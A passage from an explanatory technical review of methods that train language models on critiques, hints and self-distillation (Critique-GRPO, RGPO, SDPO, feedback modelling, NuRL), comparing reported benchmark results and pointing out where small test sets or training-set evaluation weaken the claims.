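Zhang and colleagues trained on 4,000 mathematics questions, then tested first answers on eight sets of questions, five in mathematics and three in science and general knowledge. Each figure below is the average accuracy over the eight sets. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO without some of the terms that bias its updates.

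| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO with a bare verdict | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO with a verdict and the correct answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO with a step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

The method beat GRPO on other models too, by 5.1 points on Llama-3.2-3B and 3.9 on Qwen3-32B. It also beat a simpler two-stage procedure, which trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO until the model stopped improving and then trained it to imitate correct revisions of its remaining failures. That procedure reached 43.2%, so mixing the revisions in during training seems to help. The method took 245 GPU-hours on this model instead of 240, though that figure presumably leaves out the computation used for GPT-4o's critiques.

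The improvement was narrower than the averages suggest, because most of it came from two small tests, AMC 2023 with 40 problems and AIME 2024 with 30. For Qwen2.5-7B, these tests account for 3.7 points of the 4.4-point average lead over Dr. GRPO. The model solved nine more problems on AMC and two more on AIME, and its average lead on the other six tests was 1.0 point. For Qwen3-8B, the same two tests account for 2.5 of the 3.8 points. Zhang and colleagues also report the best result from each training run, which tends to favour lucky scores on small tests.

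The *ablation*, in which they added the parts of the method one at a time to GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, has the same weakness.

| Version | Average | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2% | 42.5% |
| Without the penalty for drifting from the original model | 42.7% | 40.0% |
| With one revision, chosen at random | 43.3% | 52.5% |
| With one revision, a right one if possible | 44.0% | 45.0% |
| With the shaping function | 47.1% | 62.5% |

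The revisions add only 1.3 points, even when training favors correct ones. The shaping function adds 3.1 points, but 2.2 of those come from solving seven more AMC problems. The AMC score changes by several problems from one row to the next, even when the overall average barely changes. On Minerva, a larger test, the score fell from 41.0% to 36.8% when the researchers added the shaping function. The function may well help, but these numbers don't establish by how much.

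The bare verdict also did surprisingly well. For Qwen2.5-7B, it produced almost half of the full method's lead over Dr. GRPO. Yet in the earlier test of revisions, a similar model solved only about 7% of the questions it had failed after being told its answer was wrong, compared with 55% after a critique. If correct revisions were the only source of the gain, the verdict should have been nearly useless. Some of its lead could come from extra sampling, since Critique-GRPO gives a failed question up to seven revised attempts on top of its first seven, while GRPO samples only eight answers.

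When Zhang and colleagues swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions, the model's answers became erratic and its performance fell. Longer critiques didn't improve performance. The model averaged 46.0% with critiques of about 2,079 tokens and 47.1% with critiques of about 683 tokens.

### Does the critic have to be stronger?

Zhang and colleagues also varied the critic, which helps show whether the learner is simply absorbing a larger model's knowledge. With Qwen2.5-7B as the learner, the average score was 46.8% with critiques from Llama 3.1 405B, 47.1% with critiques from GPT-4o, and 48.0% with critiques from DeepCritic-7B, a small model trained to write them. The differences are too small to rank the critics, but a critic of the learner's own size did as well as much larger ones.

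Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% when it acted as its own critic and could see the correct answer while writing critiques. That is almost the same as with GPT-4o as the critic, and 4.4 points above GRPO. Zhang and colleagues also report a higher pass@k.

In the stricter version, the model judged and critiqued its answers without seeing the correct ones. It reached 66.1%, 2.3 points above GRPO, even though GRPO used the correct answers for scoring. A verdict alone gave 66.0%, so the critiques may have added little beyond their verdicts. Qwen3-8B was also strong on the training questions, and after GRPO it failed only 3.75% of them four times in a row. Its judgments of its own answers were therefore probably right most of the time, which may not hold for harder questions.

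Revisions by a weaker model were less useful. Qwen3-8B reached 65.6% after training on revisions of its failed answers written by Qwen3-8B-Base, which was shown the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these revisions were of lower quality and less like Qwen3-8B's own answers. This is a reason to have the model being trained write its own corrections where it can, even if another model writes the critiques.

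### Letting the model write its own lesson

In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), after a poor first attempt, the model reads feedback from the environment and writes a *reflection* on what to do differently. It then tries again, seeing only the task and the reflection. The reflection earns the same reward as the second attempt, so the model also learns to write useful reflections. If the second attempt does well enough, the reflection is stored in a memory that the model can consult when writing later ones.

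The training uses GRPO on the first attempt, the reflection and the second attempt, each with its own context in the prompt. A separate imitation step then trains the model to produce the successful second attempts when the prompt contains only the task. As in rejection sampling, this step ignores failures and uses no baseline.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. They used half as many rollouts per attempt as plain GRPO to keep the amount of computation similar. The tasks were FrozenLake, the grid-crossing task from the previous section; Sokoban, in which the model pushes boxes onto targets; and HotpotQA, in which it searches for the facts it needs to answer a question. The table gives the average reward, out of a maximum of 1. In the version without reflection, the model reads its first attempt and a general request to improve.

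| Model and task | GRPO | Full method | Without memory | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| OLMo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| OLMo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

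The set-up helps to explain why the largest gain, from 0.06 to 0.87, was on Sokoban. Shi and colleagues did not give the model the rules of either grid game, so it had to discover what the symbols meant and what its actions did. Those rules are the same on every board, so once the model has stated them correctly in a reflection, it can use them on every later one. Similarly, in the experiments by Song and colleagues, one correction can apply to a whole family of puzzles. HotpotQA has no hidden rules of this kind, and the gains there were smaller.

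Reflection clearly helped, but a second attempt can help without it. On Sokoban, Qwen scored 0.59 without reflection, ten times the score of plain GRPO. On FrozenLake, the same version scored 0.60, well below GRPO's 0.86, so adding a second attempt and an imitation step doesn't always help. Memory mattered less, and it slightly hurt OLMo on Sokoban. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model with weak reflections may store bad advice and keep reusing it. They don't report a version without the imitation step, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from training on the bare task.

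### Hints that shrink as the model improves

Phan and colleagues' method, RGPO, replaces the critique with part of a reference solution and adjusts how much of that solution the model gets. The model gets no hints during the first pass through the training questions. If it never solves a question during a pass, the next pass reveals one more segment of the solution. If it solves the question at least once, the next pass hides a segment. The method is designed to give the model roughly the smallest hint that makes each question solvable.

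The formula that Phan and colleagues derive shows when the hints begin to recede. With K attempts without hints, each succeeding with probability p, the hint shrinks on average once

p > 1 − 2^(−1/K).

For the four attempts used with language models, the threshold is about 16%, so a model begins to lose help with a question before mastering it.

In each later pass, the model answers both with and without the hint. Ordinary GRPO trains it on the unhinted answers. The trainer keeps a hinted answer only if it scores higher than every unhinted one, and then trains the model to produce that answer from the question alone. When scores are 1 or 0, the model therefore imitates a hinted answer only if all its unhinted attempts failed. Song and colleagues gradually reduce the weight of revised attempts as the first answers improve, while RGPO stops using hinted answers for a question as soon as one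 unhinted attempt succeeds.

This filter was essential in the simulation. Phan and colleagues made the reference solutions wrong about three of the eight kinds of difficult decision. A policy that imitated the solutions directly scored 12.8% on hard problems, and RGPO without the filter did about as badly, because it imitated wrong answers along with right ones. With the filter, RGPO reached 99.5%, while plain GRPO stayed at 0.0%. RGPO needed only 7.4 accepted answers per run on average, because the same few decisions recur across the simulated problems and each accepted answer helps with many others.

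The gains with a real language model were much smaller. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on competition mathematics and tested it without hints on four sets of mathematics problems. Its average accuracy was 16.1% before training, 19.7% after GRPO and 26.8% after RGPO. HINT, a rival method that gives the model general advice instead of pieces of the solution, reached 21.8%. On three tests outside mathematics, RGPO averaged 32.2% and GRPO 28.3%.

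The GRPO baseline looks weak, however. It improved the model's MATH500 score by only 4.2 points, whereas Zhang and colleagues gained 13.2 points on the same test by applying GRPO to the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Part of RGPO's lead may therefore come from a poor run of the baseline.

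## Learning from the text of the feedback, token by token

The methods in the previous section train the model on a second answer it writes. Two methods from early 2026 use the feedback without training on a second answer. Hübotter and colleagues have the model reread its failed answer alongside the feedback, and measure how the probability of each token changes. Song and colleagues train the model to predict the critique.

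### Rereading a failed answer

Hübotter and colleagues call their method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. For programming problems it works as follows.

1. The policy samples eight answers to a question, and a program tests each one.
2. For each answer, the trainer builds a second prompt from the question and some feedback. If any answer in the group passed, the feedback is that correct program. If none did, it is the error message from the answer itself. The prompt ends with an instruction to solve the question correctly.
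3. The trainer places the original answer after this second prompt and computes the probabilities that the model now gives to each token.
4. The update moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with it.

The model with the feedback in its prompt is the *self-teacher*, and the model without it is the student. The self-teacher only rereads an existing answer, which is much faster than sampling a new one because a computer can process all the existing tokens in parallel.

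The loss is

L = Σₜ KL(π(· | x₀, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x₀, c, y_<t)),

where c is the feedback and y_<t is the answer up to position t. For two distributions p and q over the next token, KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible tokens. The trainer treats the self-teacher's distribution as fixed, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

Hübotter and colleagues prove that lowering this loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a different advantage. GRPO gives every token in answer i the same number, while SDPO gives a separate number to every possible token v at every position t:

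GRPO: Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the group)

SDPO: Aₜ(v) = log [π(v | x₀, c, y_<t) / π(v | x₀, y_<t)].

The ratio inside the logarithm is the reciprocal of a single token's importance weight. SDPO never multiplies these ratios over a whole answer, so it avoids the extreme weights described in the previous section.

### A worked example

In an example from the paper, Qwen3-8B has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It answers with `list(range(1, n + 1))`, which includes n because Python's `range` stops just before its second number. The feedback is "Don't include n." The correct code is now `list(range(1, n))`, so the mistake begins at the plus sign.

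Hübotter and colleagues show the change in each token's probability only as a colour, so the probabilities below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic at the position after `range(1, n`.

| Next token | Student | Self-teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.25 |
| `))` | 0.04 | 0.85 | +3.06 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | 0.05 | +1.61 |

The plus sign gets a large negative advantage, and the closing brackets get a positive one even though the student didn't write them. Words such as `def` and `return` get advantages near zero, because the feedback hardly affects them. GRPO would give all the tokens the same negative advantage, or zero if every answer in the group had failed.

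However, the self-teacher scores each token given everything the student wrote before it. Once the student has written the plus sign, the self-teacher can only score ways to continue from `n +`. SDPO therefore teaches the model where to depart from its wrong answer, but unlike the methods in the previous section, it doesn't train the model on the complete corrected program.

The loss also does little for tokens to which the student gives a very low probability. The push on a token's score is the student's probability for it, multiplied by the difference between its advantage and the average advantage. For the closing brackets in the table, that is 0.04 × (3.06 + 2.00), or about 0.20. If the student had given them a probability of 0.0001, the push would be about 180 times weaker, even with the same self-teacher probability. In the programming runs, SDPO also computed separate advantages only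 for the student's 20 most likely tokens at each position and treated all the others as one token.

### Higher scores on the training problems

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The model solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers.

Both the feedback and the token-by-token advantages contributed to SDPO's improvement over GRPO. When the researchers averaged the advantages over each answer, giving every token the same value, SDPO still beat GRPO but did worse than the full version. They also trained a copy of the model to imitate correct programs written by the self-teacher. This required twice as many generated answers, and the copy reached 42.7%. All the programs came from the self-teacher as it was before training, so the result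 may understate what imitating revisions written during training could achieve.

The main weakness of these results is that the model was tested on the same problems it trained on. SDPO used half of each problem's test cases in training, and the evaluation used all of them. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with half of the problems set aside for testing. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 training steps. For the training problems, it counts only the test cases not used in training.

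| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

SDPO taught the models to write programs that passed unseen tests on problems from training, but it didn't help with new problems. The training half held only about 65 problems, and the model saw each one about a hundred times, which left more room for memorisation than a larger collection would. But models trained with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of steps did improve on new ones.

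With the Qwen models, SDPO's lead was temporary even on the training problems. It was ahead after 80 steps, where Hübotter and colleagues compared the methods, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps and led by two to four points after 200. With OLMo, SDPO stayed ahead.

Adhinarta and colleagues also found that Qwen3-14B produced fewer distinct programs per training problem when trained with SDPO than with GRPO. The self-teacher's prompt may explain this. When an answer passes, the prompt presents that same answer as the correct solution, so the self-teacher can predict almost every token by copying, and the update reinforces the program's exact wording.

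They describe a teacher that would avoid this problem. It multiplies the student's probability for each answer by exp(R/β), where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one and β is a positive constant, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This makes all right answers more likely by the same factor. The researchers prove that a small step towards such a teacher changes the weights in the same direction as a step that raises the expected reward. A self-teacher that has seen one correct program, by contrast, is likely to favour programs similar to it. On the Qwen3 models, SDPO's updates were less aligned than GRPO's with the direction that would raise reward on held-out problems, and SDPO's updates often pointed away from it.

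### Science questions and tool use

Hübotter and colleagues kept separate test questions for their experiments on four sciences and the use of software tools. The environment returned only a score, so SDPO used a correct answer from the same group of attempts as feedback. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged about 70% across the five subjects and two models, compared with about 67% for GRPO.

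Nearly all of that lead came from chemistry, where SDPO was 6 points ahead with Qwen3-8B and 23 points ahead with OLMo-3-7B. In the other eight comparisons, it led by an average of 0.4 points and trailed in three. When the researchers chose the best settings for each task separately, the 23-point lead shrank to 12, but SDPO also gained a clear lead in physics.

Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on the other four. After SDPO training on chemistry, accuracy on materials science fell from 59.0% to 36.0%. Training on any of the four sciences with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the remaining subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by 1 or 2. Tool use was the exception. Training on it with SDPO raised the average by 0.9 points, while GRPO lowered it by 2.1.

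Hübotter and colleagues had found much less forgetting after their programming runs. The average score on a set of general tests fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO. Those tests measured abilities such as following formatting instructions and broad knowledge. The two results don't contradict each other, because a model could keep those abilities and still lose accuracy on science questions that resemble its training questions but need different reasoning.

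### Which feedback helps most

To find out which feedback was most useful, Hübotter and colleagues varied what the self-teacher saw on the programming problems.

| In the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher before training | Student after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Correct program from the same group | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both kinds of feedback | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both kinds and the failed answer | 39.3% | 44.5% |

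Giving the self-teacher error messages as well as correct programs barely changed its accuracy, but it raised the student's by 5.7 points. SDPO's standard prompt includes the error message only if no answer in the group passed, so the extra gain probably came from problems on which every attempt failed. GRPO would have given no update on those problems.

Showing the self-teacher the failed answer as well did harm. Its program then produced the same output as the failed one in 30% of cases, compared with 10% when the failed answer was omitted. This is a reason to leave the failed answer out of the second prompt.

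He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, propose a way to compare kinds of feedback without training on each one. They measured the self-teacher's initial lead over the student, then trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench with six different prompts for the self-teacher. The prompts ranged from no added text through general advice to another attempt's solution with feedback. The student's final gain was about 1.5 times the self-teacher's initial lead, and that lead accounted for 95% of the variation in gains between the six prompts.

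The rule can't be exact, because two self-teachers in the table above started with practically the same accuracy and their students finished 5.7 points apart. A better self-teacher also doesn't guarantee progress on new problems, as the losses reported by Adhinarta and colleagues show. The initial lead may still be useful for rejecting bad prompts with little compute, since feedback that doesn't improve the self-teacher's answers is unlikely to help the student much.

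### Model size and a stable teacher

SDPO depends on the model's ability to work out from the feedback what it should have written. Hübotter and colleagues found that it clearly beat GRPO with Qwen3-8B, beat it only slightly with Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3 model, and did worse with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. The rule from He and colleagues also held in their tests of four Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which suggests that size helps because larger models are better self-teachers.

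Adding ordinary rewards to SDPO can help weaker models. When Hübotter and colleagues gave GRPO's advantage a weight of 0.9 and SDPO's a weight of 0.1, the 0.6B model did much better than with SDPO alone, but larger models did slightly worse. These results all come from the training problems, so they don't establish that larger models would gain more on new ones.

The self-teacher also has to change slowly. It normally shares its weights with the student, so any fault that training introduces also enters the target for the next update. Hübotter and colleagues compared four versions by their best accuracy in the first 90 steps.

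| Self-teacher | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always the current model | 36.1% |
| Frozen at its original weights | 48.8% |
| Slow-moving average of the student's weights | 49.3% |
| Mostly the original model's predictions, with some influence from the current model | 50.6% |

The version without any safeguard eventually broke down completely. In the third version, each update sets the self-teacher's weights to an average of 99% their current values and 1% the student's. A frozen self-teacher did almost as well as the two that improved during training, so most of the benefit came from stability.

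With a frozen self-teacher, the student still finished well above the self-teacher's initial score of roughly 42%. This is possible because the student solves more problems as it improves, which adds more correct programs to the self-teacher's prompts.

To improve stability in the science runs, Hübotter and colleagues also replaced KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, point out that this measure never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, so no single token can dominate the loss. In the worked example, the KL at the plus sign is 2.00 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.43.

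### Shorter answers

SDPO also led to much shorter answers than GRPO. Averaged over the science and tool-use tasks, Qwen3-8B wrote 256 tokens per answer after SDPO and 821 after GRPO. For OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 344 and 1,095. On chemistry, OLMo's answers were up to eleven times shorter with SDPO, and more of them were right.

Hübotter and colleagues take this as evidence of more efficient reasoning, and some of the text that SDPO removes is clearly useless. In one example, the model is given the structure of a molecule and must choose which of four numbers describes how the molecule divides between oil-like and watery liquids. After GRPO, the model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong number. After SDPO, it wrote 764 tokens and chose the right one. But it did so by stating that such molecules usually fall between 2.0 and 3.0 and picking the only option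 in that range, without calculating the number.

A self-teacher with a correct answer in its context rarely expresses doubt, so SDPO trains the student to leave out hesitation and checking. This does little harm on questions that require recall or a sensible estimate, but it has reduced accuracy in mathematics, as a later section explains.

### An experiment in which feedback did not help

In *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, Barnes (2026) tried SDPO on a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks came from KernelBench, which asks for programs that perform a calculation on a graphics processor faster than a standard version. Barnes first trained the model with GRPO on 80 tasks, then adapted it to five test tasks with a few further updates. When the self-teacher received the results of running each program, 26.3% of the adapted model's programs were both correct and faster than the standard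 version, compared with 30.4% when it received no feedback.

| Run | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6% | 38.8% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 23.8% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 28.8% |

The comparison is noisy. The percentages in each run are based on 160 programs, so the gaps amount to five, eight and seven programs. The version with feedback did worse in all three runs, but if feedback made no difference, all three runs would still favor the same version a quarter of the time. Results also varied by 15 points or more between runs, but this affected both versions alike, so it matters less for the comparison than having only five tasks.

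The experiment also may not have tested feedback fairly. Without any adaptation, about 40% of the model's programs met the same standard, so neither version of SDPO improved the model. The version without feedback may have changed it very little, because its self-teacher had almost the same prompt as the student, and its predictions would have nearly matched the student's. By the end of the GRPO training, 98.4% of the model's programs were correct, so much of the feedback probably reported how fast a program ran without indicating which part was slow.

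Barnes suggests that feedback is redundant when the score is detailed, as a measured speed is, and that a model of this size may already have learned the information in the error messages. Both explanations are plausible, but this experiment can't distinguish them from the others. The experiment is evidence against relying on a few quick updates on a new task, but it provides little evidence about longer training on failed tests and error messages.

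### A self-teacher in a commercial model

Cursor uses a self-teacher on a larger scale in Composer 2.5. The model is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its coding sessions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single bad tool call has almost no effect on the final score. The hint about available tools, described earlier, lets the engineers correct the turn with the bad call. They apply the KL loss only to that turn and continue to train on the reward for the whole session. They also used the method to improve coding style and how the model communicates with users.

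This may be safer than SDPO because the hint describes a desired behaviour rather than the solution to a particular problem, so the model has less to memorise. The ordinary reward also still favours solving the task. Cursor's account shows that training with a self-teacher is practical in a model of this size, but it doesn't measure how much the self-teacher helps.

### Predicting the critique

If feedback doesn't change the model's predictions, SDPO's advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from it. The method that Song and colleagues call *feedback modelling* can still learn in this case, because it treats the critique as text to be predicted. After each attempt, the trainer gives the model the question and the answer, asks for a critique, and raises the probability of the critique that the outside critic wrote. The loss is

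ℓ = −E[log π(c₀ | x₀, y₀) + log π(c₁ | x₁, y₁) + …],

where the prompt also contains a request for a critique. The trainer adds this to ordinary two-turn reinforcement learning and maximises

J_multi − λℓ,

with λ setting the weight of the prediction task. The answers count as fixed text in ℓ, so the loss directly trains the model only to criticise them. Any improvement in the answers comes from the fact that the same weights do both jobs.

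The method provides a training signal even when all eight answers to a question fail, because the model is still trained to predict every word of the eight critiques. Song and colleagues also analyse a simplified model early in training. If a fraction ε of answers succeed, estimating even one component of the reward gradient takes about 1/ε rollouts, or a thousand at a success rate of 0.001. The successful answers may also carry information about only a few of the internal features that the model needs. Song and colleagues prove that predicting critiques can train the neglected features, provided that the critiques are varied enough to cover them. The proof doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will improve.

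The experiments used the same learner, critic and tasks as the self-distillation experiments in the previous section. The table shows results for the model's first answers, given without feedback. The last row shows a judge model's scores for stories, out of ten.

| Test | GRPO, two turns | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
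| Shortest Path | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, smaller training set | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, larger training set | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024, smaller training set | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Story writing | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Two-turn GRPO is the same procedure with λ set to zero, so the difference between the first and last columns shows the effect of predicting critiques. Predicting them added more than 50 points on Knights and Knaves and on Shortest Path, and four to six points on MATH500. Feedback modelling also beat self-distillation on all the puzzles and on MATH500, although its lead on Knights and Knaves was only about 16 problems out of 200. Self-distillation did better at writing. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques of puzzles and mathematics are easier to learn to predict than critiques of writing.

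On Shortest Path, critiques didn't improve the untrained model's second attempts. By the rule He and colleagues propose, a self-teacher with no initial lead should produce almost no gain. Predicting the critiques still worked, though the two-turn training may also have taught the model to use them along the way.

As with self-distillation, some of this gain probably comes from a stronger model's solutions. In the earlier grid example, the critique lists every cell on the correct route, so the learner has to solve the task to predict the critique. A critique that only pointed out the blocked cell would better test whether learning to recognise mistakes helps a model avoid them.

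Song and colleagues trace the idea of predicting what follows an answer to 2016 work on dialogue. They also mention Code World Model (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on large numbers of recorded Python runs. These records show what a program does at each step, and developers can produce them without a stronger model to write critiques.

### Criticising its own answers in use

A model that can predict an outside critic's feedback can also take the critic's place. After training, when that feedback is no longer available, the model can answer a question, write its own critique and revise its answer.

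Song and colleagues tested up to five rounds of this on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500. They compared it with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's critiques according to whether the next answer was right. On MATH500, models trained with and without that reward alone improved by similar amounts over the rounds. Adding critique prediction made the improvement much larger. An example from a good critic shows what a useful critique contains, which the model can't see from a reward based only on whether the next answer was right.

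Almost all of the improvement came in the first few rounds. The experiment compared only models that criticise themselves, so it does not show whether using the same computation to generate several independent answers would have worked as well.

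## Whether feedback reaches answers that repeated sampling does not

Several of the methods above raised first-answer accuracy by a wide margin, but a model can improve this much just by producing correct answers reliably that it used to produce occasionally. Reward-only training often does no more than this. The stronger claim for feedback is that it leads a model to answers the untrained model would not have produced in thousands of attempts.

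### An argument from information

Suppose that a right answer has a probability of one in a million, and training raises it to one in a hundred. Information theory measures this change in bits, with one bit for each doubling:

log₂(0.01 / 0.000001) = log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits.

If the model can't work out the answer by reasoning further, those 13 bits must come from outside it. They can come from the environment that runs its programs, from a critic or from an answer key.

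Scores carry information too, but very little when success is rare. Song and colleagues describe a right-or-wrong score as a single bit per rollout. It holds that much only when success and failure are equally likely. For a success rate p, the average is

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

| Success rate | Average information in one score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits |
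| 0.001 | 0.011 bits |
| 0.000001 | 0.00002 bits |

At a success rate of one in a million, the model would need about 620,000 scores to collect 13.3 bits, which is not much better than waiting to find the answer by chance. Text can hold far more information than a score. One test report in Hübotter and colleagues' paper gives the input, the program's output (6) and the expected output (22.875). If the model could not predict the first four digits of the expected output at all, those digits alone would carry about 13 bits, although the model would still have to work out from them what its program got wrong.

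A model can fairly be said to have extended its own abilities when the information in the feedback comes from running programs or searching documents. It has learned by experiment, and an agent with the same tools can keep learning that way in use. If the information comes from a stronger critic, the model has been taught something the critic could already do.

An answer key is harder to classify. Someone had to solve each training question first, but each answer adds little information, at most 2 bits for a question with four options and about 10 bits for a whole number from 0 to 999. The key also contains no method, so a model that turns a bare answer into a useful explanation has produced that explanation on its own.

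The argument is not conclusive, because the answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so a model can make a right answer more likely through computation alone, for example by criticising its own solution and trying again. The argument also applies only to the questions used in training. The model has received no information about the answers to new questions, so any new success on them must reflect something more general that it learned, regardless of where the feedback came from.

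### SDPO on one question at a time

GRPO learns nothing from a question until an attempt succeeds. SDPO can start earlier, because an error message changes the self-teacher's predictions even when every attempt has failed. Hübotter and colleagues tested whether this makes the first success come sooner. They gave Qwen3-8B one LiveCodeBench question at a time, sampled 16 programs, updated the model on the feedback, and repeated this for up to 2,750 attempts. They did this five times per question, starting each time from the original model.

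Discovery@k is the chance of at least one success in the first k attempts. For a model that never changes, it equals pass@k. The experiment used this measure to compare SDPO with two baselines that left the model unchanged. The first drew 2,944 independent samples per question. The second was a long conversation in which the model saw the feedback on its earlier attempts. On the hardest questions, this conversation reached its length limit after about 1,000 attempts, and from then on the oldest feedback was dropped.

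Hübotter and colleagues called a question hard if 64 independent samples had less than a 50% chance of including a right answer, and very hard if the chance was below 3%, which means a success rate below about one in 2,100 per sample. They kept only the questions that at least one of the three methods had solved, which left 19 hard questions, nine of them very hard. All the percentages below would be lower if the set included questions that no method solved.

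| Solved within 2,750 attempts | SDPO | Independent samples | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 very hard questions | 53.2% | 41.5% | 35.6% |
| All 19 hard questions | 78% | 72.3% | 68.4% |

Independent sampling solved the ten easier questions reliably, so SDPO's whole lead over it comes from the nine very hard ones and depends on few successes. Independent sampling never solved five of the nine, and for each of the other four, the reported average number of attempts needed for a success is 1,466, which is what one success in 2,944 samples would give. The 41.5% therefore represents only four correct programs among 26,496 samples.

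SDPO succeeded in about 24 of its 45 runs on these questions, or roughly once in 3,300 attempts, compared with once in 6,600 for independent sampling. This difference could be due to chance, because an unchanged model with SDPO's success rate would still produce four or fewer successes in 26,496 samples about 9% of the time. Even if the doubling is real, it is a gain of one bit. SDPO's success rate may have been higher late in the runs, since the first attempts in each run come from a model that has barely changed.

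Hübotter and colleagues highlight question 3, which only SDPO solved. The earliest success in SDPO's five runs came after 321 attempts, or 20 updates, while neither of the other two methods solved the question within 2,750. SDPO's runs averaged 1,987 attempts, counting a failed run as 2,750, which implies that at least two succeeded. If exactly two did, SDPO's success rate was about one in 5,000 attempts. An unchanged model with that rate would have a 55% chance of failing 2,944 times in a row, so question 3 doesn't establish that SDPO reached an answer that the original model could not.

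Question 10 is somewhat better evidence. SDPO needed 938 attempts on average and succeeded in at least four of its five runs, while independent sampling never found a solution. The conversation also produced a solution, after 1,706 attempts on average, so feedback may have helped in both forms.

SDPO was also faster on some questions. It reached a 22% chance of success on the very hard set with about a third as many attempts as either alternative, and on two easier questions it needed fewer than 30 attempts while independent sampling needed more than 300. But it was slower than independent sampling on eight of the 19 questions. Across the very hard set, the average number of attempts needed fell only from 2,180 to 1,739.

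One result suggests that the updates build on each other. The original model scored 0% on all nine very hard questions when it read feedback on a failed attempt and tried again, so a single reading of the feedback was not enough. Accumulating feedback in a conversation without changing the weights did no better than sampling without feedback.

SDPO used no stronger model or written solution in this experiment, so any new information came from the tests. The experiment isolates the effect of test feedback more clearly than any other on this question, but each run trained the model for a single problem. When Adhinarta and colleagues used SDPO to train models on many programming problems, accuracy on new problems fell.

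### Hints only after every attempt has failed

In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether their method, NuRL, expands what a language model can learn, using questions that were not in the training set.

1. Before training, the model reads each question with its correct answer and explains why the answer is right.
2. It condenses the explanation into a general hint that names the knowledge needed without giving the answer.
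3. During training, it answers each question eight times without the hint. If any answer is right, GRPO proceeds as usual.
4. If all eight are wrong, the model answers eight more times, seven with the hint and one without. The unhinted attempt makes it less likely that all eight are right, which would again leave GRPO with nothing to learn from.

The hints start only after ordinary GRPO has stopped improving the model, and the model gets none during testing. A version that used hints from the start and on every question scored 53.4% on MATH500, compared with 58.0% for the full method.

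Chen and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on about 8,300 mathematics and science questions. Averaged over six tests, NuRL raised single-attempt accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points over GRPO with the same number of training steps and 16 rollouts per question. Their larger claim is about pass@1024, which they measured for Llama-3.2-3B. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and Date Understanding has 250 questions about calendar dates.

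| Solved at least once in 1,024 attempts | Untrained | GRPO | NuRL, own hints | NuRL, o4-mini's hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 67.2% | 63.6% | 69.7% | 95.2% |
| Date Understanding | 85.4% | 86.4% | 94.0% | – |

On GPQA, NuRL with the model's own hints beat GRPO by 6.1 points, or about 12 questions. Part of that gap arises because GRPO lowered the model's score. Expansion has to be judged against the untrained model, and NuRL's gain over that model was 2.5 points, or five questions.

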